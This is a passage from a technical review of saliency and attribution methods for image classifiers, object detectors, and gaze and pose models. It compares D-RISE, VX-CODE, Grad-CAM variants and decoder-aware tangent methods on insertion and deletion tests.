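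D-RISE hides many cells at once, so it captures part of this effect. The average IoU over all possible masks is 0.75 when the front is visible, 0.75 when the rear is visible and 0.67 when the middle is visible, so the two ends correctly rank above the middle. But a heat map has only one value per region, so it can't show that the ends matter as a pair.

*Making Sense of Dependence* directly estimates the interaction between two image patches. It measures how strongly the output depends on the visibility of both together, then subtracts how strongly it depends on each alone. When a classifier recognised a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. The paper also explained YOLOv4's detections using D-RISE's similarity score, but it measured only the effects of single patches. This took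 34 seconds per photo, compared with 155 for D-RISE.

VX-CODE, the method of Yamauchi and colleagues, looks for groups of patches that work together. Its reward for a set of visible patches is D-RISE's similarity without the objectness, again for the best-matching candidate box. Starting from an empty image, the search tries adding each possible group of r hidden patches to the visible ones, runs the detector each time, and keeps the group that gives the highest reward. It then repeats this step. The search is greedy, so it never undoes an earlier choice. The heat map gives the most importance to the patches chosen first. A second version starts from the full photo and, at each step, removes the group whose loss lowers the reward most.

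Suppose only the IoU counts and the search adds one part of the surfboard at a time (r = 1). All three parts tie at first, and if the search picks the middle, it needs all three to recover the full box. If it adds two at a time (r = 2), it finds the front and rear in the first step. Something similar happened with a real photo of a mug. VX-CODE missed the rim and the handle with r = 1 but found them early with r = 2 or 3. Even r = 1 takes some account of combinations, because it evaluates each new patch together with those already visible.

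Adding and removing patches can give different explanations of the same detection. For another surfboard, a real one, the version that adds patches selected the board and the sea around it, while the version that removes them selected only the board. The two maps are consistent because the sea helps the detector when little of the board is visible, but removing the board itself destroys the detection fastest.

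Searching for groups is slow. If the photo is divided into 64 patches, the first step with r = 2 has to test 2,016 pairs. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore form pairs from only the 30 patches with the best individual rewards, which leaves 435, and they stop using pairs after choosing the first tenth of the patches. For one detection, these shortcuts cut the time from 768 seconds to 96 with little loss in the scores. However, a patch that is useful only as part of a pair may not make the top 30.

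When the object's box covers a fifth of the photo or less, VX-CODE considers only patches whose centres lie in the box or within about a seventh of the photo's width or height of it, so it can't find a contextual cue on the far side of the photo, whereas D-RISE can.

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds one region at a time, with less computation than an ordinary greedy search, which rescores every remaining region after each choice. PhaseWin scores all the regions once, takes the best, and uses its gain as a reference. It discards the weakest regions, sets aside those with middling gains for a later round, and rescores only a small window of the most promising ones. When the gains in the window fall too far below the reference, it starts a new round.

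Gu and colleagues tested this on Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in words. With each photo divided into 50 regions, PhaseWin ran the detector about 537 times per explanation, compared with 2,549 times for the full greedy search. Its insertion score was only slightly lower, at 0.48 compared with 0.52. Discarding regions early could lose one that becomes useful only once others are visible, but they set the threshold so low that this rarely happens.

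High scores for search methods need careful interpretation. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that methods like D-RISE score regions in a way that wasn't necessarily optimised for the insertion test. VX-CODE, however, chooses patches to make the insertion curve rise as fast as possible. Yamauchi and colleagues also use the version that adds patches for the insertion test and the version that removes them for the deletion test, with the search's reward as the score. Part of VX-CODE's lead over D-RISE on these tests therefore comes from optimising what they measure, and a search that used the combined reward could get the best scores on both without showing which patches determined the box.

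## Angles, gaze directions and poses: when raw outputs are converted before use

The number a network computes for a box edge is nearly the edge itself, but other outputs need a real conversion. The gaze arrows mentioned earlier consist of three numbers, which a fixed rule rescales to length 1, leaving only the direction. A model that predicts the time of day from a photo outputs a sine and a cosine, which a rule turns into an angle on a 24-hour clock. Pose models, which predict how an object is rotated, output four, six or nine numbers that a rule turns into a rotation.

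Bin Zaqy and Bent call this rule the decoder. They write the whole model as x → z = f(x) → y = π(z), where x is the image, f the network, z its raw output, π the decoder and y the prediction.

The raw output holds more information than the prediction. The arrows (3, 4) and (6, 8) differ in length but point the same way, so a decoder that keeps only direction treats them as equal. If a gaze network produces longer arrows for brighter photos, a map of the raw coordinates will mark the bright pixels, and someone debugging the model could waste time on lighting that doesn't affect the predicted gaze.

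### What the decoder discards

The derivative of the decoder separates the changes that matter from those that don't. When the decoder rescales an arrow to length 1, it is:

Dπ(z) = (1/‖z‖)(I − ppᵀ), with p = z/‖z‖

Here ‖z‖ is the arrow's length and p is its direction. The matrix ppᵀ picks out the part of a change that lies along the arrow, and subtracting it from the identity matrix I leaves the sideways part. Dividing by ‖z‖ is needed because the same sideways change turns a long arrow less than a short one.

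The vector z = (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0.6, 0.8) lengthens z without turning it, and the formula gives zero. Adding (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to z, turns it by about 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees. Adding (1, 0) both lengthens and turns z, because (1, 0) splits into (0.36, 0.48) along z, which the decoder discards, and (0.64, −0.48) at right angles to it.

Bin Zaqy and Bent adapt existing gradient methods by passing the gradients through this derivative. They call these tangent methods, because the sideways part is tangent to the circle or sphere of possible directions. They also prove three propositions about what goes wrong when this step is skipped.

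**Proposition 1** concerns networks that make identical predictions. Multiply a network's raw output by a positive factor c(x) that varies from image to image but equals 1 for the image being explained. Every prediction stays the same. But if s is the explained quantity, its gradient becomes:

∇(s∘cf) = ∇(s∘f) + ⟨z, ∇s(z)⟩ ∇c

The added term is zero for every c only if ⟨z, ∇s(z)⟩ = 0, which means that s doesn't change as the arrow gets longer. The sum of the coordinates, a common choice, doesn't meet this condition. At z = (3, 4), the product is 3 + 4 = 7, so a pixel with a slope of 0.1 in c gains 0.7 in importance without affecting the prediction any more.

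Any single smooth number computed from the raw output has blind points, which are directions at which a small turn leaves the number unchanged (**Proposition 2**). There are at least two for every arrow length, because the number has a highest and a lowest value on the circle (or sphere) and is flat at both. For a weighted sum s(z) = vᵀz, the blind points are the directions v and −v.

The sum of a sine and a cosine, for example, is insensitive to small changes in direction near 45 degrees. If the arrow has length 1, turning it from 0 to 1 degree raises the sum from 1.000 to 1.017, but turning it from 45 to 46 degrees changes the sum only from 1.4142 to 1.4140. At exactly 45 or 225 degrees, the gradient of the sum contains no information about direction, so a map based on it can show only what affects the arrow's length.

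Proposition 3 is about Integrated Gradients, which moves gradually from a baseline image (such as a blurred copy) to the real one and adds up each pixel's gradients along the way. There are two natural ways to adapt it to angles. The direct version adds up the gradients of the angle at every step. The endpoint version adds up the gradients of the raw coordinates and projects the totals once, using the final arrow.

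In the direct version, the importances sum to the total change in the angle, and an input that affects only the length gets zero. In the endpoint version, they sum to r·r′·sin(Δθ), where r and r′ are the arrow's final and initial lengths and Δθ is the difference between its final and initial angles. An input that affects only the length can then get a nonzero importance.

Bin Zaqy and Bent illustrate this with f(a, b) = eᵇ(sin a, cos a), in which a sets the angle and b sets only the length. The path is a straight line from (0, 0) to (π/2, 1).

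| | Importance of a | Importance of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.57 | 0 | 1.57 |
| Endpoint | 5.28 | −2.56 | 2.72 |

The −2.56 comes from using the arrow's final direction to judge earlier changes. At the start, the arrow lies along the cosine axis, and b lengthens it. By the end, the arrow lies along the sine axis, where a push along the cosine axis would turn it backwards. The endpoint version therefore counts the early lengthening as a backward turn.

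### Errors at midnight

Angles cause a separate problem because they wrap around, as clock times do. A prediction that moves from 23:50 to 00:10 has changed by 20 minutes, but subtracting one time from the other gives 23 hours and 40 minutes.

LIME is a perturbation method that hides random combinations of image segments and fits a linear model to the outputs, then uses the model's coefficients as the segments' importances. If it fits the angle directly, a segment that slightly shifts the prediction past midnight, where the angle wraps around, can appear very important. Bin Zaqy and Bent instead fit the sine and cosine separately and combine the coefficients afterwards. On four networks that predict the time of day, hiding the pixels this version ranked highest moved the prediction 0.14 to 0.76 hours further, on average, than hiding those ranked highest by ordinary LIME.

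Wrapping can also make the test inaccurate, so the test has to measure the distance between two angles the shorter way round the circle. A similar problem arises when a model describes rotations with quaternions (sets of four numbers), because q and −q represent the same rotation, but a formula that ignores this puts them 360 degrees apart.

A common measure of a model's error still depends on the arrow's length, because it takes the arccosine of the dot product between the predicted and true arrows without first rescaling the prediction. An arrow of length 0.9 that points in exactly the right direction then gets an error of 26 degrees, or 1.7 hours on the clock. Bin Zaqy and Bent used this measure to choose which versions of their four time-of-day networks to keep, then corrected it and rescored them.

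### Images with a known answer

Bin Zaqy and Bent built small synthetic images in which they knew which pixels the prediction depended on. The left half of each image encodes a direction. The right half holds a striped pattern whose contrast sets only the length of the arrow. Separate branches of the network process the two halves, so the right half cannot affect the decoded prediction, and any importance an explanation assigns to it is an error.

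The table gives the share of importance assigned to the relevant half. "Raw Grad-CAM" here weights each position by how strongly it affects the raw coordinates, whether along the arrow or sideways.

| Method | Angle on a circle | Direction in space | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.28 | about 0.75 |
| Tangent Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME, adapted to directions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

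For directions in space, raw Grad-CAM put 72% of its importance on pixels that could not change the prediction. That figure comes from only 30 test images, and Bin Zaqy and Bent couldn't explain why the results for rotations were so much better. The tangent method's perfect scores follow from the mathematics, so they mainly confirm that the test works.

They also tested the blind points, using a network that predicts rotations as quaternions. The map for the coordinate sum put about 96% of its importance on the relevant half when the sum was sensitive to changes in the rotation. Near a blind point, that share fell to about 50%.

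Real networks rarely keep direction and length in separate branches. To see how much the separation matters, Bin Zaqy and Bent fed a growing share of the left half's features into the part of the network that sets the length. They trained 35 networks, five at each of seven levels of mixing. Information never flowed the other way, so the right half still had no effect on the direction, and any credit it received was still wrong.

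The tangent method's lead over the raw one shrank steadily, from 0.63 with no mixing to 0.40 when 90% of the input to the length part came from the left half. In a separate network that processed the whole image in one stream, the lead for Grad-CAM was only 0.007 or less. This network was also deeper and pooled its features differently, so mixing may not be the only reason for the smaller lead. The 72% is therefore best read as an example of how bad the error can get, and is weak evidence of its typical size in an ordinary gaze model.

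### Gaze and pose in real photos

For real photos, Bin Zaqy and Bent again hid pixels. They painted the highest-ranked ones black and measured how far the prediction moved, in degrees or hours. A larger shift is better, unlike with the deletion score.

They compared the sum of the raw coordinates with what they call the full differential, which tracks every way the decoded prediction can change. The pose rows also differ in the network's raw output.

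| Task | Pixels hidden | Raw sum | Full differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 10% | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Gaze | average of 10% to 90% | 8.0° | 9.1° |
| Pose, four raw numbers | average of 10% to 90% | 47.8° | 56.6° |
| Pose, six raw numbers | average of 10% to 90% | 48.9° | 63.0° |

Hiding 10% of the pixels moved the predicted gaze 44% further when the pixels were chosen using the tangent maps rather than the raw maps, and the shift was larger in all five training runs. This advantage had disappeared by the time 70% of the pixels were hidden. All the test images came from one person, whose photos were also used to decide when to stop training.

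The raw sum of the three coordinates lost sensitivity to direction. A gaze can shift sideways or up and down, but the sum responds to only one mixture of the two, so a region that moves the gaze in the other way gets little credit. Removing false credit for the arrow's length can't explain the 44%, because these gaze networks already rescaled their output to length 1.

The pose experiment with six raw numbers shows this more clearly because it included a third explained quantity. Its decoder turns the six numbers into a rotation matrix with nine entries, and Bin Zaqy and Bent made one set of maps for the sum of those entries. This sum depends only on the decoded rotation, so it is unaffected by anything the decoder discards, as Proposition 1 requires. Yet the maps scored 49.2 degrees, almost the same as the 48.9 for the raw sum and 13.8 degrees worse than the full differential.

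Ignoring the discarded directions stops a map from crediting pixels that have no effect on the prediction, but the map can still miss pixels that do. An object can turn about three independent axes, and any single sum follows only one combination of them. The full differential makes a map for each axis and combines the maps' magnitudes.

However, some of the 14.1-degree gain over the raw sum may be due to a ReLU, which was applied to the maps for the two sums but not to the full-differential map. A ReLU can erase important regions, as it does for box edges.

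The way a method handles positions can evidently matter as much as which quantity it explains. LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, weights each position by its own gradient instead of an average. In the pose networks with four raw numbers, tangent Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM on the raw sum by 8.8 degrees, but LayerCAM on the raw sum beat tangent Grad-CAM by about 2.6 degrees. The tangent and raw versions of LayerCAM performed almost equally.

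Sliding a black patch over the photo, the simplest perturbation method, also did better than the tangent maps on gaze in the one network where Bin Zaqy and Bent compared them. Hiding the pixels it ranked highest moved the predicted gaze by 11.0 degrees on average, compared with 9.5 for tangent Grad-CAM. The patch method needed 169 runs of the network per photo.

### Time of day from plants

The results for time of day were mixed. Bin Zaqy and Bent trained four networks on photos of plants and tested one version of each. The table gives the average change in predicted time, in hours.

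| Method | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | EfficientNetV2-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, raw sum | 2.10 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| Grad-CAM, tangent | 1.58 | 1.32 | 1.94 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients, raw | 6.16 | 7.06 | 6.34 | 8.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, direct | 6.16 | 7.07 | 6.36 | 8.39 |

Tangent Grad-CAM did better on two networks and worse on the other two. Following the angle directly made almost no difference for Integrated Gradients, even though the guarantee in Proposition 3 applies only to the direct version.

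In a smaller test on 100 photos, they compared six explained quantities for the same ResNet18 network. The cosine alone came first, at 2.95 hours, and the two quantities that ignored the arrow's length came last, at about 1.65. They don't conclude that the deletion test is wrong. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the image, but hiding a tenth of the image is a large change. Features that affect the cosine or the length may also shift the time when they are fully hidden.

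About 90% of each photo was already black because the researchers had masked out everything but the plant. Painting those pixels black changes nothing, so any map that stays on the plant gets credit in the test, whether or not it ranks the parts of the plant correctly.

Time of day has the same decoder problem as gaze, even though it is not a location. This kind of unfaithfulness therefore depends on how a model encodes its answer, and it does not affect a box edge that the network outputs directly as a single number.

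### The same gap in class scores

Class scores also go through a decoder, the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total to get probabilities. Grad-CAM normally explains the raw dog score, before this conversion. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, just as changing the arrow's length in a gaze model leaves the gaze direction unchanged.

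Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, proved the equivalent of Proposition 1. Adding the same function of the image to every class score can change each score's gradient to anything without changing the classifier's behavior. They were puzzled that maps of raw scores nevertheless tend to look sensible. They hypothesized that a trained network's score for "dog" also captures how typical the image is of dogs in general, and that the maps partly reflect this typicality rather than the choice between classes.

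Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give the derivative of the softmax. For the probability p of class c and the score s of class i, it is:

∂p_c/∂s_i = p_c(δ − p_i), where δ is 1 if i = c and 0 otherwise

A pixel that raises all the scores equally does not change any probability, but a map of one raw score may still mark it as the most important pixel in the image.

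Suppose a classifier knows only three classes, and three parts of a photo add the following amounts to their scores (the numbers are invented).

| | Furry body | Upright ears | Blue eyes | Total score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.71 |
| Wolf | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.26 |
| Shih-tzu | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.04 |

In a map of the husky score, which explains why the model said "husky", the body matters most, then the ears, then the eyes. Explaining why it said "husky" and not "wolf" requires the difference between the two scores. The body and the ears cancel, which leaves only the eyes. For "husky" and not "shih-tzu", the ears count for 2 and the eyes for 1. Each map can be faithful to the question it was made for, but the first would badly mislead someone who wants to know why the model didn't say "wolf".

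The difference between two scores doesn't change when both rise by the same amount, so it passes the test in Proposition 1. But it is still a single number, so it has the same weakness as the sum of the rotation matrix's entries. The comparison with the wolf assigns no importance to the ears, even though the shih-tzu would be a much closer rival without them.

Explaining the probability brings in all the rivals at once. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows that a Grad-CAM map of a probability, before the ReLU, is a weighted sum of such comparisons:

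map of p_c = p_c · Σ p_k (E_c − E_k), summed over every other class k

E_c and E_k are the maps of the raw scores. More likely rivals have more weight, so in the example the eyes get 0.21, the ears 0.05 and the body 0.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an earlier test of this idea on a bird species classifier. They chose photos in which the runner-up species had a probability above 0.1, then blurred everything except the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as supporting the runner-up. Before blurring, the runner-up had an average of 0.29 of the combined probability of the top two species. This share rose to 0.46 with maps of its raw score and to 0.76 with maps of its probability, so the raw-score maps were much worse at finding what distinguished the two species.

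When a network is almost certain of its answer, the map of the probability is close to zero everywhere, because the probabilities of all the other classes are close to zero. Cai gives the example of an axolotl that a network recognised with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The map of the probability failed to highlight the animal, but the map of the raw score did highlight it. Cai proposes explaining the raw score plus the logarithm of the probability.

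For this reason, Lerma and Lucas suggest using raw scores for Grad-CAM and probabilities for methods like Integrated Gradients, which combine gradients along a path and are less likely to have them vanish at every point. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite, with relatives of Grad-CAM doing better on probabilities and integration methods doing better on raw scores. A study is therefore hard to interpret if it doesn't state whether it explained raw scores or probabilities.

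### Which question a map answers

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions people ask about a classification by whether they involve a comparison and by whether they concern one class or a group of classes.

| | One class | A group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| **No comparison** | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| **Comparison** | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

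Mixed questions are also possible, such as "why husky and not other dogs?". Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) explain the gap between two class scores using visual concepts instead of pixels in *Contrastive Concept Importance*. They report whether each concept's effect is shared by both classes, confined to one, or directly contrastive.

The usual deletion test covers only the question "why husky?". For comparisons, Elisha and colleagues hide the regions that a map marks as favouring one class over another, and measure how far the balance of probability shifts towards the other class. They adapted each explanation method to the question, in most cases by explaining a difference between scores. These are their results for the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos:

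| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Comparison between two classes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Score-CAM | 14.6 | 22.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.7 | 22.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.5 | 13.5 |
| SHAP | 20.3 | 15.9 |

Iterated Integrated Attributions, which integrates gradients through several layers of the network, came first on both. Integrated Gradients beat SHAP (a method that estimates each pixel's average contribution) on deletion and lost to it on comparisons. The same swap appeared on two other collections of photos and with a second network. The two columns contain scores for different maps, so the swap could reflect how well each method worked after adaptation as well as the change of question. Whatever the cause, a method's rank on "why husky?" did not determine its rank on "why husky and not shih-tzu?", although both questions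 are about what the animal is.

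## Detector explanations scored separately on class and on position

Most tests of detector explanations score them only on the class, or give a single score that combines the class and the box. Neither kind of test can show whether explanations are less faithful about where an object is than about what it is. The most direct evidence available comes from a few comparisons that score class and position separately.

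If explanations are less faithful about position than about class, most explanation methods should score worse on the box than on the class when tested on the same detector and detections. This should hold for both the insertion and deletion tests, after correcting for scale. The same methods should not score as badly on a continuous number unrelated to location.

The claim would be doubtful if methods scored as well on the box as on the class, if the gap changed direction between insertion and deletion, or if the other kind of number gave equally poor results. If only gradient methods scored worse on the box, the cause would probably be those methods rather than location.

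### Putting a probability and an overlap on one scale

Scores based on class probability and IoU usually aren't directly comparable, because the two measures both run from 0 to 1 but rarely cover the same part of that range. On an empty image, the probability of "dog" usually falls close to zero. The IoU may stay higher, because many tests use the best match among all the detector's candidate boxes, and one of them may overlap the target by luck.

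Suppose a map for a class score and a map for a box are equally good, but the IoU never falls below 0.30 (an invented figure).

| | Class score | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the full image | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Value on the empty image | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.475 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.45 | 0.35 |
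| The same, divided by the range | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The box map looks much worse on deletion and better on insertion, and both impressions are wrong. Subtracting deletion from insertion cancels the floor of 0.30. Dividing by the range (0.90 for the class, 0.70 for the IoU) then shows that the maps are equally good. For a single curve with area A, the same correction is:

normalised area = (A − value on the empty image) / (value on the full image − value on the empty image)

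Angles are harder still to compare. In Bin Zaqy and Bent's tests, hiding pixels moved gaze predictions by about 9 degrees and pose predictions by about 60. The larger shift doesn't mean the pose explanations are better, because the angles expected by chance also differ between the two tasks. Two random directions in space are 90 degrees apart on average, and two random rotations are about 126 degrees apart.

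Ranking the methods separately on each output avoids comparing scores in different units, but ranks don't show how close the scores were, and they depend on which methods a study included. Placing each method's score on a scale from a random ordering of the pixels to the best known ordering is more informative, though few studies report enough data to do this.

### One map, two scores

Xiang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing six explanation methods on five detectors from the DETR family. They tested all five detectors on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photos, and two of them also on low-light photos (ExDark) and street scenes (Cityscapes), for a total of nine combinations of detector and dataset. They kept only detections with the right class and with confidence and IoU both above 0.5.

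Three of the methods use gradients: Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, and ODAM. Two use perturbation: D-RISE, and VPS (visual precision search), which here divides the image into 50 regions and looks for a small set that supports the detection. The sixth is their own method, EIVE, which uses the detector's attention weights. Each candidate detection in a DETR-type model comes from a "query", a list of numbers that gathers information from the image over several layers. EIVE works as follows:

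1. Find the query whose final prediction best matches the target, measured by class probability times IoU.
2. Take that query's attention map from each of the six layers.
3. Average the six maps in two ways, giving more weight to layers where the query already matched the target. The arithmetic average keeps regions that are bright in only some layers, while the geometric average suppresses them.
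4. Multiply the two averages together and take the square root.

EIVE takes less than a tenth of a second per object on COCO, compared with 18 to 56 seconds for D-RISE. But the same query produces both the class and the box, so EIVE can't make separate maps for class and position.

The test has the same limit for every method. Xiang and colleagues scored a single map twice, once by class confidence and once by IoU. Their results therefore show how well one map serves both outputs, and not how well a method could explain the box if a researcher asked it to. These are the scores for one detector, Deformable-DETR, on COCO:

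| Method | Insertion, class | Insertion, IoU | Deletion, class | Deletion, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIVE | 0.387 | 0.477 | 0.321 | 0.162 |
| VPS | 0.310 | 0.255 | 0.314 | 0.153 |
| ODAM | 0.273 | 0.287 | 0.332 | 0.181 |
| D-RISE | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.320 | 0.164 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.120 | 0.070 | 0.430 | 0.276 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.464 | 0.281 |

VPS comes second on insertion for the class but fourth for the IoU, behind ODAM and D-RISE. On deletion, it comes first for both. To see whether this holds more widely, we can rank the six methods from 1 (best) to 6 (worst) within each of the nine combinations and average the ranks.

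| Method | Insertion, class | Insertion, IoU | Deletion, class | Deletion, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIVE (attention) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| VPS (perturbation) | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| D-RISE (perturbation) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| ODAM (gradient) | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ (gradient) | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Grad-CAM (gradient) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

Methods rank differently on class and on position, but the direction of the difference depends on the test. ODAM ranks higher on position than on class under insertion, and lower under deletion. D-RISE shows the same pattern, although it is a perturbation method, and VPS shows the opposite. A general weakness in explaining position wouldn't reverse like this. Part of the reversal may be real, however, because insertion rewards finding regions that are enough to place the box, while deletion rewards finding regions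 the detector needs to place it, and these needn't be the same.

Of the six methods, only EIVE ranks clearly better on position under both tests. It came first on IoU insertion in all nine combinations. This is evidence against the general claim, but it comes from the method's inventors and covers only one family of detectors.

Many of the differences behind these ranks are tiny. On plain DETR, ODAM scored 0.1961 on IoU insertion and D-RISE scored 0.1962. On another detector, Conditional-DETR, all six IoU deletion scores fell between 0.112 and 0.123. A change of half a rank in the averages could easily be noise.

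Xiang and colleagues also retrained some detectors to keep more of their attention near the object, and tested EIVE before and after. For Deformable-DETR on the low-light photos, with images resized to 512 pixels, class insertion improved from 0.286 to 0.338 while IoU insertion stayed at about 0.52. At 800 pixels, class insertion improved only from 0.284 to 0.303, but IoU insertion rose from 0.462 to 0.515. Changing the image size reversed which score improved more, so results from a single detector and setting are weak evidence about identity and location in general.

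Another problem is that they measure IoU against the box a human drew, not the one the detector originally predicted. If an umbrella's handle made the predicted box too large, hiding the handle brings the box closer to the human's and raises the IoU. A map that correctly ranks the handle first then gets a worse deletion score. Comparing with the detector's original box avoids this, because any movement away from that box lowers the IoU.

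The results also complicate the idea, from *Making Sense of Dependence*, that deletion favours compact maps and insertion favours diffuse ones. EIVE's maps are by far the most compact in most of these tests, yet its lead is larger on insertion. Xiang and colleagues suggest that broad maps like those of VPS do well on deletion because deletion then removes an object and its surroundings together. A map's shape probably affects its score, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

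### A separate map for each output

A comparison is fairer when each method explains the output it is tested on. Yamauchi and colleagues did this separately for the class and the box, using 1,000 detections for each. For the class, their method VX-CODE searched for the patches that best restored the predicted class's probability. For the box, VX-CODE and D-RISE used only the IoU with the detector's original box, and the gradient methods merged maps of the box's four edges.

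The class test used Faster R-CNN and the box test used DETR, so the detector changed along with the output. Deletion scores were worse in the box test than in the class test for all seven methods, but insertion scores were better for five. D-RISE, for example, went from 0.089 to 0.397 on deletion and from 0.864 to 0.881 on insertion. A raised floor would produce this pattern, as in the invented example above. The IoU probably has such a floor here, because the test accepts the best-matching candidate box whatever its class.

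VX-CODE searches directly for a high score on each test, so its results give a rough idea of what is achievable. Dividing each method's insertion-minus-deletion gap by VX-CODE's gap removes most of the difference in scale, and a value of 1 in the table means a method did as well as VX-CODE. Yamauchi and colleagues also tested both detectors with the combined score, which multiplies the class and box similarities. This helps separate the effect of the detector from that of the output. SSGrad-CAM and SSGrad-CAM++ are versions of Grad-CAM that account for position.

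| Method | Class, Faster R-CNN | Combined, Faster R-CNN | Combined, DETR | Box, DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| ODAM | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| D-RISE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| SSGrad-CAM | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

In the first and last columns, every method except Grad-CAM gets closer to VX-CODE on the class than on the box, which seems to support the claim. For ODAM, however, the change of detector could account for the whole difference. ODAM falls from 0.84 to 0.60 between the two middle columns, which use the same score on different detectors.

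The change of detector accounts for much less of the difference between the class and box columns for D-RISE and SSGrad-CAM++. With the combined score, their results fall by only about 0.04 and 0.03 when the detector changes, but they fall by 0.16 and 0.26 from the class column to the box column. These two results are probably the best support for the claim in this set of experiments. D-RISE uses perturbations and SSGrad-CAM++ uses gradients, so a problem with gradients wouldn't explain both.

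The two DETR columns are the fairest comparison in the table because the detector stays the same. Three methods do worse on the box alone than on the combined score (SSGrad-CAM++, D-RISE and Grad-CAM++), and three do better (ODAM, SSGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM). If the methods generally had difficulty with position, most of them should have done worse. The evidence is incomplete because the combined score already includes the box. Running the class-only test on DETR too would complete the comparison.

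A method chosen for its class score may explain the box less well than other methods. In the table, SSGrad-CAM++ was second only to VX-CODE on the class, but ODAM, D-RISE and SSGrad-CAM all beat it on the box. Grad-CAM++ did reasonably well on the class but came last on the box.

In Zhao and Chan's main evaluation of ODAM, the deletion and insertion scores measure only class confidence. They used the FCOS detector and objects it had located very well, with an IoU above 0.9. They rescaled the areas under the deletion and insertion curves to 0–100.

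| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 72.7 | 50.3 |
| D-RISE | 73.4 | 43.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 92.5 | 36.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 92.8 | 36.8 |

These scores show that ODAM explains FCOS's confidence about as well as D-RISE or better. They don't cover the edge maps, which Zhao and Chan present as pictures.

ODAM's lead over D-RISE also doesn't hold for all detectors. In the nine combinations Xiang and colleagues tested, ODAM beat D-RISE on insertion five times for the class and five times for the IoU. On deletion, it won three times for the class and once for the IoU. The deletion results are slight evidence that the gradient method is relatively weaker on position, but the insertion results show no such difference.

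### Detections that are wrong in one respect

Explanations matter most when a detector makes a mistake. Yamauchi and colleagues collected 200 misclassified detections from DETR, where it located the object correctly but gave it the wrong name, and 200 mislocalised ones, where it gave the right name but drew the box badly. The table gives insertion minus deletion, so higher is better.

| Method | Misclassified | Mislocalised |
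|---|---|---|
| VX-CODE, one patch at a time | 0.530 | 0.701 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.427 | 0.646 |
| D-RISE | 0.371 | 0.626 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.305 | 0.443 |
| SSGrad-CAM | 0.224 | 0.238 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.177 | 0.155 |
| ODAM | 0.170 | 0.355 |

All the methods except Grad-CAM scored higher on the mislocalised detections, often by a wide margin. This seems at first to contradict the claim.

The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two groups contain different objects. The misclassified ones may be smaller, darker or partly hidden, which could make them harder to explain for reasons unrelated to the type of error. The score also combines class and position in both groups. When a detector labels a bicycle correctly but draws a bad box, a map can get a good deletion score without showing why the box was wrong. If the map highlights the wheels, hiding them removes the class evidence and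 the combined score drops sharply.

In one photo, the detector called a dog a bird, and VX-CODE highlighted the sky. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that the training photos of birds often contained sky. In another photo, the detector drew the wrong box around a bicycle, and VX-CODE highlighted the rider's face and legs. In a third example, the box for a person also took in a chair, and the highlighted area included a towel covering the chair.

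These causes are plausible and would be easy to check more directly. Replacing the sky should change the label from "bird" back to "dog" without moving the box. Removing the towel should move one edge of the person's box inwards without changing the label. Recording the label and the box separately would show whether a region caused the specific mistake or only supported the detection as a whole.

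Attention maps are especially poor at separating class from position. Xiang and colleagues examined DETR predictions with nearly perfect boxes (IoU above 0.9) but wrong labels. In several, the detector labelled a person as a bed, and its attention had spread to a pillow, a quilt or a wooden board. The pillow may well have caused the wrong label. But the same query also placed the box accurately around the person, and the map doesn't show which highlighted regions contributed to that.

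### When another object keeps the score up

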